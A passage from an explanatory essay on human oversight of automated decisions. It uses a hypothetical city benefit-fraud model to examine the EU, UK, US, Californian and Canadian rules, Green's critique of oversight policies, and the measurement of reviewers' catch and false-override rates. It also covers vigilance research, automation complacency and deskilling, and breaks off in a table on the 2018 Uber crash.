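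The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. It has no separate category for approving an output before it takes effect. The closest heading, in the part on remote biometric identification, covers technical ways to prevent unreviewed identification outputs. That part also has a heading on keeping reviewers independent, which matters because a second reviewer who merely follows the first adds no protection.

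Headings on risk scenarios and the "reaction timeframe" come before the measures. If the city stops a claimant's payment on Monday and rent is due on Friday, an overseer has four days to prevent the harm, so a monthly review of samples would be too slow. Other headings cover overload and systems too fast for humans to intervene in real time. The clause on measures left to deployers has a heading on limits to residual risk, which could matter to the city if those limits stop suppliers from passing most of the risk to caseworkers.

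The draft standard has separate headings for the disregard, override and reverse functions, and for the transition to a safe state. It also has a heading on testing for automation bias, which goes further than Article 14's wording about awareness of that bias. If the final standard requires providers to show test users wrong outputs and count how many they catch, it will come close to imposing a duty to make oversight work. A test without a pass mark would achieve much less. The headings on awareness and testing share one page, whereas the part on biometric identification runs over three.

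The standard will probably have little effect on staffing. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page on the draft from the British standards body BSI, describes the standard as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The city's supplier would be the main user, and the city would still set the number of caseworkers.

The draft is still under development, according to a list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, so no one can rely on it as a standard yet. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, decided that AI standards could skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, with comments held over for the next version. A flaw that a critic pointed out in September 2026 could therefore remain in the first edition.

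Providers that follow the finished standard will be presumed to comply only once the European Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. They can also comply in other ways.

An international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, is also in preparation. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists it as a draft from November 2025, with an enquiry period that ended on 16 February 2026. Its title indicates that it offers guidance, and an ISO standard doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act unless the EU adopts it for that purpose.

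### When a human's part counts under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to the city, and the overseer's role can determine whether a decision counts as automated under that article.

Under the data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, consider all the relevant data, and have some actual influence on the result. The guidelines set no minimum time per case or rate of overrides.

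The EU's highest court, the CJEU, went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the credit agency SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

The court applied three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The score was calculated automatically, and it significantly affected the applicant because, according to the German court, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. Since the score played a "determining role", producing it was itself an automated decision.

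The CJEU also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a "decision", the applicant couldn't get an explanation from SCHUFA, which had made no decision, or from the bank, which generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

That gap matters less for the city, which runs the model itself and can't claim that someone else made the decision. But the model's flags could still count as automated decisions if they nearly always determine what happens next. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a deployer could meet the AI Act's oversight duties in full and still make an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

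High agreement between caseworkers and the model doesn't by itself show that the flag was decisive. If only 1% of the flags were wrong, careful caseworkers would approve about 99% of all flags. But 300 of the city's 1,000 flags are wrong, so caseworkers who overrode only ten would have approved at least 290 wrong flags.

If the flag counts as an automated decision, the city needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. The most likely is a law that authorises the processing. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as something such a law could cover. The CJEU held that the law must include safeguards, including the right to human intervention and to challenge the decision, and can't override the GDPR's general principles. With such a law, the city could open investigations automatically and have a person reconsider them when a claimant objects.

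According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which such decisions are allowed. Companies could also automate decisions necessary for a contract even where a human could make them. The EU's data protection bodies want the law to keep prohibiting automated decisions in principle.

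The digital rights group EDRi, in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), reported that a draft compromise among the member states appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22's structure. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, when the Council of the EU announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has agreed its own position. The present Article 22 applies until the two sides adopt a law.

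### Tests in Britain and North America

Britain has already loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose changes to these rules took effect in February 2026, lets organisations automate most decisions that significantly affect people if they tell those people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, including health data, so a British city would have less freedom to automate decisions about disability benefits than about many other claims.

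The British Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, and ministers can make regulations on which cases count as having meaningful involvement. The wording is clearer than "solely", but it leaves regulators and courts the difficult task of deciding what is meaningful. The ICO has found that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently, which suggests that they need more help with it.

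California's privacy rules define human involvement more precisely. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the technology's output, review it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who sees only a score of 62 out of 100 would fail this test but could pass by also reading the application. If no reviewer passes, the company must notify applicants, explain the technology on request and, with exceptions, let them opt out. Companies must comply from 1 January 2027.

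The 2023 text of Canada's directive requires a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, and requires the process to include specific points at which a human intervenes. The final-decision rule does not specify how careful the human's review must be.

The US memorandum M-25-21 is even vaguer. Agencies must ensure "suitable" human oversight, intervention and accountability for high-impact uses and, where practicable, build in a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. They must also train the AI's operators and, where appropriate, offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency can't avoid the high-impact label just by putting a person in charge of the decision.

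| Rule | What it requires of the human | What changes if the human's role is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The ability to understand, monitor, override and stop the system | Nothing: the system stays high-risk |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Authority, competence and actual influence | The limits on solely automated decisions no longer apply |
| UK data act of 2025 | Meaningful involvement in taking the decision | The special safeguards for automated decisions no longer apply |
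| California's privacy rules | Understanding of the output, review of other relevant information, and authority | The duties to notify, explain and offer an opt-out no longer apply |
| Canada's directive, Levels III and IV | Intervention during the process, and the final decision | Nothing: the impact level stays the same |
| M-25-21 | Oversight suitable for the use | Nothing: the use stays high-impact |

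Under the European, British and Californian data rules, an organisation can avoid duties by adding a human reviewer, which gives it an incentive to exaggerate what that reviewer does.

### Ben Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, made the best-known case against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and found three approaches: they restricted solely automated decisions, required that officials keep their discretion, or required human input to be "meaningful". His argument runs roughly as follows:

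1. The policies rely on human oversight to protect people from the errors and biases of government algorithms.
2. People are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them.
3. The policies therefore offer little protection, while making it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms and to blame front-line staff when something goes wrong.

Green would replace this with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

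#### Do the rules rely on the overseer?

Green's first premise fits the data protection rules much better than the AI Act. Under the data protection rules, having a human reviewer can remove other protections. The AI Act treats oversight as one requirement among several, so a supplier with poor data would be in breach even if the city hired excellent caseworkers.

The AI Act has a similar weakness in one of its exemptions from high-risk status. The exemption covers systems that detect patterns in past decisions, and it relies on "proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias could affect those reviewers too, and that Article 14 doesn't address this because it applies only to high-risk systems.

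#### Can people do the task?

Green supports the second premise with research, much of it experimental, on how people use algorithmic advice. The 41 policies can't support it because they show what lawmakers expected of overseers, not how overseers performed. The strength of his argument depends on how well the research results apply to trained staff handling real cases.

TechDispatch (2025), a briefing from the EDPS, supports much of Green's diagnosis. It lists common but flawed assumptions, such as that automation doesn't influence human judgement, that operators have the authority to decide, and that a decision isn't automated if a human supervises the system. But it also recommends remedies, including enough time for review, better interfaces, training and audits. If a caseworker with seven minutes per flag misses most errors, the cause may be staffing rather than a general human inability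 to catch them.

Even if Green accepted this, he could rightly object that the laws let organisations claim the benefit of such remedies without proving they work. Article 14 doesn't expressly require a trial in which overseers face known errors, and neither do the British or Californian tests.

#### Do the rules legitimise bad systems?

The third step is a causal claim that the survey can't establish. Establishing it would require evidence that governments adopted algorithms they would have rejected without a promise of human oversight. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights found that organisations relied strongly on oversight to reduce risk, which is consistent with Green's account. Amsterdam cancelled Smart Check even though it had planned for three employees to handle each flagged application.

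Whether the oversight rule helps claimants depends partly on whether the city would have used the model without it. Suppose the model wrongly flags 300 people a month and the city's caseworkers catch 40% of those errors, so that 120 people avoid a needless investigation and 180 don't. The rule has helped 120 people if the city would have used the model anyway, but it has contributed to 180 needless investigations if the city adopted the model only because the rule made it look safe. Even then, the model should be compared with the old method, and more than half of the investigations that Amsterdam's caseworkers started by hand found no wrongdoing.

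The worry about blame is easier to support. TechDispatch cites the researcher Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technical system's reputation. The AI Act places its duties on providers and deployers, so the caseworker who approved the flag doesn't breach Article 14, but a manager could still discipline them for approving it.

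Green's alternative, institutional review, depends on agencies' evidence about their own projects, and impact assessments show how selective that evidence can be. The review also happens mostly before launch, when nobody knows which claimants the model will get wrong. Johann Laux, who co-wrote the paper on automation bias, proposed in 2024 to design oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated. His proposal keeps human overseers but uses collective decisions, limited terms and outside accountability to avoid relying on any one of them.

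#### Dignity and the right to contest

Another reply is that accuracy isn't the only reason to involve a person. According to *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, by the lawyer Thomas Helbing, Article 22 protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision and is closely tied to human dignity. On this view, a claimant about to lose rent money is owed a hearing from someone who can understand the situation and take responsibility for the outcome, even if that person makes as many mistakes as the model.

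Dignity can justify a human role only when the person actually considers the case, so it is a good argument for a hearing but a poor one for routine approval. Having a caseworker clear a flag in 15 seconds, without speaking to the claimant, is hardly more respectful than leaving the decision to software. Most claimants would probably also prefer a correct payment to a human signature.

Contestability, the claimant's ability to challenge a decision, gives caseworkers a more promising task than monitoring flags, where they have to find errors that nobody has pointed out. If a cleaner objects to a decision and brings the employer's rota, the caseworker knows where to look and has evidence that the model didn't have. Green's doubts about people's ability to supervise algorithms apply less directly to reviewing challenges, although a caseworker may still defer to the original flag.

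Being able to contest a decision helps only people who know about it and have the time and confidence to object. If one in ten of the 300 wrongly flagged claimants objects, the other 270 get no hearing. Those who object may also differ from those who don't, for example by speaking the language better or having help from a welfare adviser. The city would still need caseworkers to look for errors in the files of people who don't object.

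## How to measure whether an overseer catches errors

The city can't tell whether its caseworkers catch wrong flags just from how often they agree with the model and how many flags they override, the two figures it can produce most easily. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). The rate would be 95% if the system was wrong 5% of the time and officers rejected only its mistakes, but also if they rejected one recommendation in twenty at random.

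Override counts have the same problem. Suppose the caseworkers override 155 of the 1,000 flags in a month. If all 155 flags were wrong, the review spared 155 people a needless investigation. If the caseworkers picked files at random, about 47 of those flags were wrong and 108 were right, so the city has about 61 more errors than it would have had without review.

A very high agreement rate is still a good reason to look more closely. According to Data Protection Report (2019), Britain's ICO wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs.

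### When review reduces errors

Whether review helps depends on three rates:

- *e*, the error rate: the share of the reviewed outputs that are wrong
- *h*, the catch rate: the share of those wrong outputs that the overseer corrects
- *f*, the false-override rate: the share of the correct outputs that the overseer wrongly rejects

For each output reviewed, the overseer removes h·e errors on average and adds f·(1 − e). Review therefore reduces errors only if

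h·e > f·(1 − e), which rearranges to e > f / (h + f)

Suppose the city's caseworkers have a catch rate of 40% and a false-override rate of 5%. They correct 120 of the 300 wrong flags and wrongly override 35 of the 700 right ones. Together, these 155 overrides reduce total errors by 85, from 500 to 415, including the 200 missed claims that caseworkers never see. At 20 minutes per flag, the city spends about four hours of review for each net error removed.

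The break-even error rate for these caseworkers is 0.05 / 0.45, or about 11%. The city's flags are wrong 30% of the time, so review helps. But if only 10 of the 1,000 flags were wrong, the same caseworkers would fix 4 and wrongly overturn about 50 correct ones, unless they became slower to object as errors became rarer. Review that helps now could therefore become harmful if the supplier greatly improves its model.

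The same calculation works for part of the caseload. Suppose the model assigns high confidence to 500 flags, of which 25 are wrong, and low confidence to the other 500, of which 275 are wrong. Among the high-confidence flags, the caseworkers fix 10 wrong ones but overturn about 24 correct ones. If they reviewed only the low-confidence flags, they would remove a net 99 errors instead of 85, in half the time.

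Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found a real case of this in an online fact-checking experiment. When the AI was confident, people who saw its prediction were less accurate than the AI alone. The best design automated those cases and sent the uncertain ones to people. In the city, though, that design would leave 25 wrongly flagged claimants without a reviewer, and officials might reasonably reject it regardless of the totals.

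### When one kind of error does more harm

The formula treats a needless investigation and a lost flag as equally bad. Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. To account for differences in harm, let *k* be the harm of losing a correct flag divided by the harm of leaving a wrong one in place. The break-even error rate is then k·f / (h + k·f).

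If the city considers a needless investigation five times as harmful as a lost flag, k is 0.2 and the break-even rate falls to 2.4%. If the flags instead concern children at risk of abuse, and missing a real case is five times as harmful as a needless visit, k is 5 and the break-even rate is about 38%. Caseworkers with the same catch rate and false-override rate would then do more harm than good, even with 30% of the flags wrong.

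The EDPS makes a similar contrast between banking, where wrongly flagging a legitimate payment inconveniences a customer, and breast cancer screening, where a missed tumour can be fatal. It suggests that overseers may need instructions on which kind of error to watch for. Choosing k is a value judgement, so the city should set it before seeing the results. Otherwise it could pick whatever value makes its review look worthwhile.

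### Ability and readiness to object

A caseworker can raise their catch rate by getting better at telling wrong flags from right ones, or just by objecting more often. Signal detection theory separates these two effects, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it to study oversight. In this theory, each file gives the caseworker some evidence that the flag is wrong. There is more of this evidence on average when the flag is wrong, but the amounts for right and wrong flags overlap. The caseworker objects when the evidence passes a threshold.

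The ability to tell them apart is called sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"). It is the distance between the average evidence for wrong flags and for right ones, in standard deviations. If the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both,

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the curve below it. For the city, z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d′ is 1.39. A caseworker who objected at random would have a d′ of zero.

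The criterion, c = −½ × [z(h) + z(f)], measures how readily the caseworkers object. Here c is 0.95, and a positive value means they are reluctant to object. The table shows what they would do with the same ability but lower thresholds for objecting.

| Criterion | Catch rate | False-override rate | Wrong flags corrected, of 300 | Right flags lost, of 700 | Errors left in 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
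| 0.95 (now) | 40% | 5% | 120 | 35 | 215 |
| 0.61 | 53% | 10% | 160 | 67 | 207 |
| 0.30 | 65% | 16% | 196 | 112 | 216 |
| −0.55 | 89% | 44% | 268 | 309 | 341 |

Caseworkers in the first and third rows make almost the same number of errors, but those in the first row leave 180 innocent claimants under investigation, while those in the third leave 104. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns about this kind of difference and argues that an AI recommendation can shift how much evidence people require before they decide.

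The best threshold depends on the overseer's ability, how common errors are and how harmful each kind of mistake is, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out. The second row has the fewest errors, so it is best if all errors are equally harmful. The fourth is best if a needless investigation is five times as harmful as rejecting a correct flag, but caseworkers would then reject 577 of the 1,000 flags, and the city should probably reconsider whether to use this model. If only 10 of the 1,000 flags were wrong, caseworkers of this ability would make the fewest errors by almost never rejecting a flag. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) likewise finds that a tendency to accept advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can make them worse when the person is more accurate.

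If a manager tells caseworkers to be more sceptical and their catch rate rises from 40% to 65% while d′ stays at 1.39, they have not become better at telling wrong flags from right ones, though the manager may think they have. With a d′ of 2 and the original 5% false-override rate, they would catch 64% of the wrong flags without overriding any more of the right ones.

Signal detection can also measure how well an overseer catches unfair outputs, but someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Testers cannot calculate h, f or d′ until they agree on which outputs are wrong.

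### Seeded errors and second readings

The city can estimate both rates by mixing files whose correct answer it already knows into the caseworkers' normal work. X-ray screening uses a similar method, Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats at unpredictable moments and records whether the screener spots them. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, suggests "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information.

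For the city, the test files could be anonymised old claims that the model flagged and investigators later cleared. The city also needs old claims that were flagged correctly, so that it can measure the false-override rate as well as the catch rate. Testers must withdraw every test file before it affects anyone. The main weakness is that the test uses only errors that somebody has already found. If these are easier to spot than the rest, the test will overstate the catch rate.

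Small tests give very rough estimates of the catch rate. If the true rate is 40%, a test with 20 wrong flags could easily give a measured rate anywhere from about 20% to 60%. With 100 wrong flags, the range is roughly 30% to 50%, and the city would need about 370 to get within five percentage points.

The false-override rate needs to be measured at least as carefully because it is small. If caseworkers reject 5 of 100 right flags, the true rate could plausibly be between 1.6% and 11.3%. Even if the city knew the catch rate exactly, the break-even error rate could be as low as 4% or as high as 22%. Estimating the false-override rate to within two percentage points takes about 460 right flags. The two tests together would take about 275 hours of caseworkers' time and would give an average for the team, but not a reliable score for each person.

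A caseworker who catches all of a handful of seeded errors also has an infinite d′, which is not a usable score. One correction is to add 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the number of errors, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies this correction in a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates.

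Blind second review estimates how many real errors an overseer catches. Another caseworker reviews the same files without knowing the first one's decisions, and a senior colleague settles the disagreements. Suppose each caseworker correctly rejects 120 wrong flags, and 48 of those flags were rejected by both. The second caseworker then caught 48 of the 120 errors the first one caught, or 40%. This suggests that each caseworker catches 40% of all wrong flags, and that there are 300 in total, since 120 is 40% of 300.

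This works only if the two readers make different mistakes. If the same claims fool both, the readers might have 80 catches in common. The city would then calculate a catch rate of 67% and a total of 180 wrong flags, missing the other 120.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Following up on what happened to claimants seems more direct, since an investigation should show whether a flag was right. In the worked example, the caseworkers approve 845 flags, and investigators find nothing wrong in 180 of them. But nobody investigates the 155 claims that the caseworkers cleared, so the city's records can't show how many of those overrides were correct. If all of them were, the catch rate is 46% and the false-override rate is zero. If none were, the catch rate is zero and the false-override rate is 19%.

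In the selective labels problem, a decision determines whose outcome anyone gets to see. A lender learns whether someone repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer sees the job performance only of people it hires (Wei, 2020, *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*). In child welfare, agencies observe some outcomes, such as foster placement, only in cases they chose to investigate (*Ground(less) Truth*, 2023).

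The people a system turned away may be the ones it got wrong, but no one can observe what they would have done otherwise. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes can therefore be too high, for instance if the people denied bail would not have reoffended if released. Accuracy figures in the technical documentation that the AI Act requires could have the same problem.

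One statistical remedy is to assume that people with the same recorded characteristics have the same outcomes on average, whether or not anyone observed those outcomes. That assumption fails if a caseworker cleared a claim because of a phone call that nobody wrote down. The city could instead check a random sample of the overridden flags. In a sample of 50, about 11 should turn out to have warranted investigation. The check puts people under suspicion again after a caseworker has cleared them, so a quiet review of records would be better than a home visit.

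*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to compare the error rates of two decision procedures when some outcomes can't be observed. The researchers randomised whether a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw a risk tool's recommendation before choosing between cash bail and release without a deposit. They could not observe how people given cash bail would have behaved without it. But because cases were assigned at random, the share of all arrestees who would have behaved well if released, q, should be the same in both groups. The share wrongly given cash bail is q minus the share who were released and behaved well, which the researchers could observe. Subtracting one group's error rate from the other's cancels q, so the difference can be calculated from observed outcomes alone.

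The judge agreed with the tool 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation, but the misclassification rate did not change. An auditor who tracked only agreement would have recorded an effect without knowing that accuracy was the same.

The city could use this method to test a new review form on a random half of its flags. Suppose that, with the old form, investigators confirm 332 approved flags and find nothing in 90. With the new form, they confirm 320 and find nothing in 60. Caseworkers using the new form therefore approve 30 fewer wrong flags but reject 12 more right ones, which makes 18 fewer errors overall. The city can calculate this without investigating anyone the caseworkers cleared. Chance could easily produce a gap of 18 in one month, so the trial would have to run for at least half a year.

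### Testing compliance with the law

The AI Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and it isn't settled how an auditor should test oversight. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect the methods to range from checklists to experiments. A checklist might ask whether overseers know they tend to trust AI too much, have adequate training and have a stop button. This takes little effort, but a city could meet all three criteria even if its caseworkers approved every flag without reading it.

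In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while testers recorded which errors the overseers noticed and whether their overrides were right. Testers could also compare different designs. But such experiments require people who know how to run them, and a result from a hiring system may not hold for a system that decides benefits. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff.

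Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for example by running an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result. But an organisation with careless overseers can still get a very clear checklist result. It would be safer to give everyone a small test with seeded errors and run a larger one wherever the results are poor. The pass mark should also be set before the test is designed because, as Langer and colleagues warn, an organisation can justify almost any form of oversight in hindsight as the best possible option.

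The test would have to report both the share of wrong flags the overseer rejects and the share of correct flags the overseer rejects, because providers may encourage too many overrides, as Laux and Ruschemeier warn. If 700 of 1,000 flags were correct, a caseworker who rejected all of them would catch all 300 errors but also reject the 700 correct flags.

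## Noticing errors that are rare or buried in volume

A caseworker can override a wrong flag only after noticing that something is off. The city could test caseworkers with old claims to measure how many wrong flags they miss, but that wouldn't explain why they miss them. Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied why people miss things, often in people who watch screens or search X-rays.

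### Loss of vigilance during a long watch

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he designed to imitate the job. Observers watched a clock hand that moved in regular steps and had to report its occasional double jumps. Over a two-hour watch, their accuracy fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that. Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for rare but important events, and researchers call this fall in accuracy the vigilance decrement.

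*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with a phone call during the watch, a half-hour break or feedback on performance. Urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect, so emailing caseworkers a reminder to stay alert probably won't help.

Researchers still disagree about why detection gets worse. In signal detection terms, observers may become less able to tell a double jump from a single one (a lower d′), or they may want more evidence before reporting a double jump (a higher criterion). Experiments in the 1960s supported both explanations. Klein and Feltmate also discuss the simpler possibility that people stop looking for part of the time. Someone who daydreams for ten minutes makes no correct detections or false alarms in that time, so the results look much like a lower d′ combined with a higher criterion.

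The city would have the same difficulty interpreting its own test. If caseworkers catch fewer wrong flags at 4 p.m. than at 10 a.m. and also reject fewer correct ones, they may have become more reluctant to object, or they may have stopped opening the payslips. A log of the documents they opened would help the city distinguish between these explanations.

Mackworth's results apply best to an overseer who watches a live system or waits for an alert, because the double jumps in his test lasted only a moment. A caseworker can look at a claim until they decide on it, but people also miss things when they can look for as long as they like.

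### Missing what seldom appears

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. When tools were rare, they also gave up much sooner on pictures without one. Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in many other searches, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists driving hazards, baggage scans and skin lesions among them.

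The best evidence from real work comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. In the laboratory, all six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

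The two settings differed in the number of cancers, but the radiologists in the laboratory also knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. One would expect that knowledge to make them less careful, yet they missed fewer cancers.

The rarity of each kind of target also matters. Mitroff and Biggs analysed a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of them extremely rare. The results below, expressed as miss rates, are from the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

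| Study | Target | Missed when common | Missed when rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | Tools in cluttered pictures | 7% (in 50% of pictures) | 30% (in 1%) |
| Evans and colleagues | Cancers on mammograms | 12% (in 50% of cases) | 30% (in about 1%) |
| Mitroff and Biggs | Illegal items in a game | 8% (each kind over 1% of the time) | 73% (each kind under 0.15%) |

About 30% of the city's flags are wrong, but a particular kind of wrong flag can still be rare. Caseworkers who see changing incomes every day may get good at spotting the wrong flags they cause and still miss the one claimant a month whom the model has confused with someone of the same name. Errors are also rare among the claims that the model passes, where only 200 in 9,000, or 2.2%, should have been flagged. Because these errors are rare, the people who check a random sample of passed claims would probably overlook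 some of the errors in it, and the city's estimate of missed claims would then be too low.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People became much more willing to answer "nothing there", with their criterion for reporting a target rising by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) didn't change reliably. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The true effect may be smaller, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, a common sign that journals favour striking results. The researchers also lacked usable data for more than half of the qualifying comparisons.

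Some of these misses are slips. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argued that people who rarely see a target get used to answering "no" quickly, and that they miss far fewer targets if they can correct their last answer. But in later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, people still missed rare targets more often than common ones, even when they could correct their answers. Inattention may explain some of the remaining misses. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched, and concluded that this was the main reason they missed rare targets.

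I am cautious about predicting how far caseworkers' criterion would shift. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they were right, which caseworkers seldom do. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories without feedback, they instead began to count doubtful items as targets when targets were rare. A caseworker who hardly ever saw a wrong flag might therefore start objecting to harmless ones, though Caruso and colleagues note that this reversal has not appeared reliably in visual search.

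### Why a more accurate system can be harder to oversee

Suppose the city's supplier improves the model so that only 10 of its 1,000 flags are wrong. At 20 minutes per flag, a caseworker would read for about 33 hours, more than a week of review time, between wrong flags.

The research on rare targets suggests that caseworkers would then object less often. If their criterion rose from 0.95 to 1.6 and their d′ stayed at 1.39, their catch rate would fall from 40% to 18% and their false-override rate from 5% to 1%. They would catch about two of the ten wrong flags instead of four, and reject about 11 correct ones instead of about 50.

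Claimants would still be much better off overall, since eight would face a needless investigation each month instead of 180. But when the improved model wrongly flagged a claimant, a caseworker would be less than half as likely to catch the error. If the city's impact assessment had assumed a 40% catch rate, that figure would now be too high, even though nobody had changed the review.

People can also become less careful about monitoring an automated system when it has been reliable. Researchers call insufficient monitoring "automation complacency" and have found it in air traffic control, aviation accidents and simulated industrial plants, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board. The report's review of the research concludes that people detect failures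 less well when a system seldom fails.

It can be reasonable to pay less attention to a system that is nearly always right, although the word "complacency" implies a fault. A caseworker who stopped rechecking the model's arithmetic after 5,000 correct sums would have more time to spend on the payslips. This becomes a problem if the model changes and the caseworker still doesn't recheck its arithmetic.

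### Bainbridge's irony and the loss of skill

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial control by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, makes the classic argument about this. Designers automate a job because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for long periods, as Mackworth had found. Taking over requires skill, which operators lose if the machine does the work every day. They are also likely to need more skill than usual when they take over, because something unusual has probably caused the failure.

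Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant still have the skills they learned by running it manually, but later operators may never learn them. So a highly reliable system may need the largest investment in training, although its owner will see the least reason to pay for it.

The city could have this problem within a few years. Its experienced caseworkers learned to recognise suspect claims by reading all kinds of claims. New recruits would read mostly flagged ones, and if the model broke down, they would have to screen 10,000 claims without having practised on ordinary ones.

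*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) is one of the few studies to measure how well professionals detect things on their own after they start using AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and AI software can mark suspected ones on the screen. The study covered four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and still did some procedures without it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

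The researchers compared only procedures done without AI, those from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Bainbridge would have predicted this drop, but the study can't establish that AI caused it. It had no comparison group of centres that never adopted the software, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including the 734 with AI, against 795 in the first, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Doctors also found adenomas in only 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI, a lower rate than before the software was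 introduced. Either the software helped little or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, and the second possibility would explain part of the drop.

Three months also seems very short for doctors to lose a skill they had practised thousands of times. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark something. The missed adenomas would be just as dangerous, but doctors could probably break that habit faster than relearn a skill.

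### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The human operator in the driver's seat was on the loop, meaning that the car drove itself while she monitored it and was supposed to take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera that faced her.

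| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
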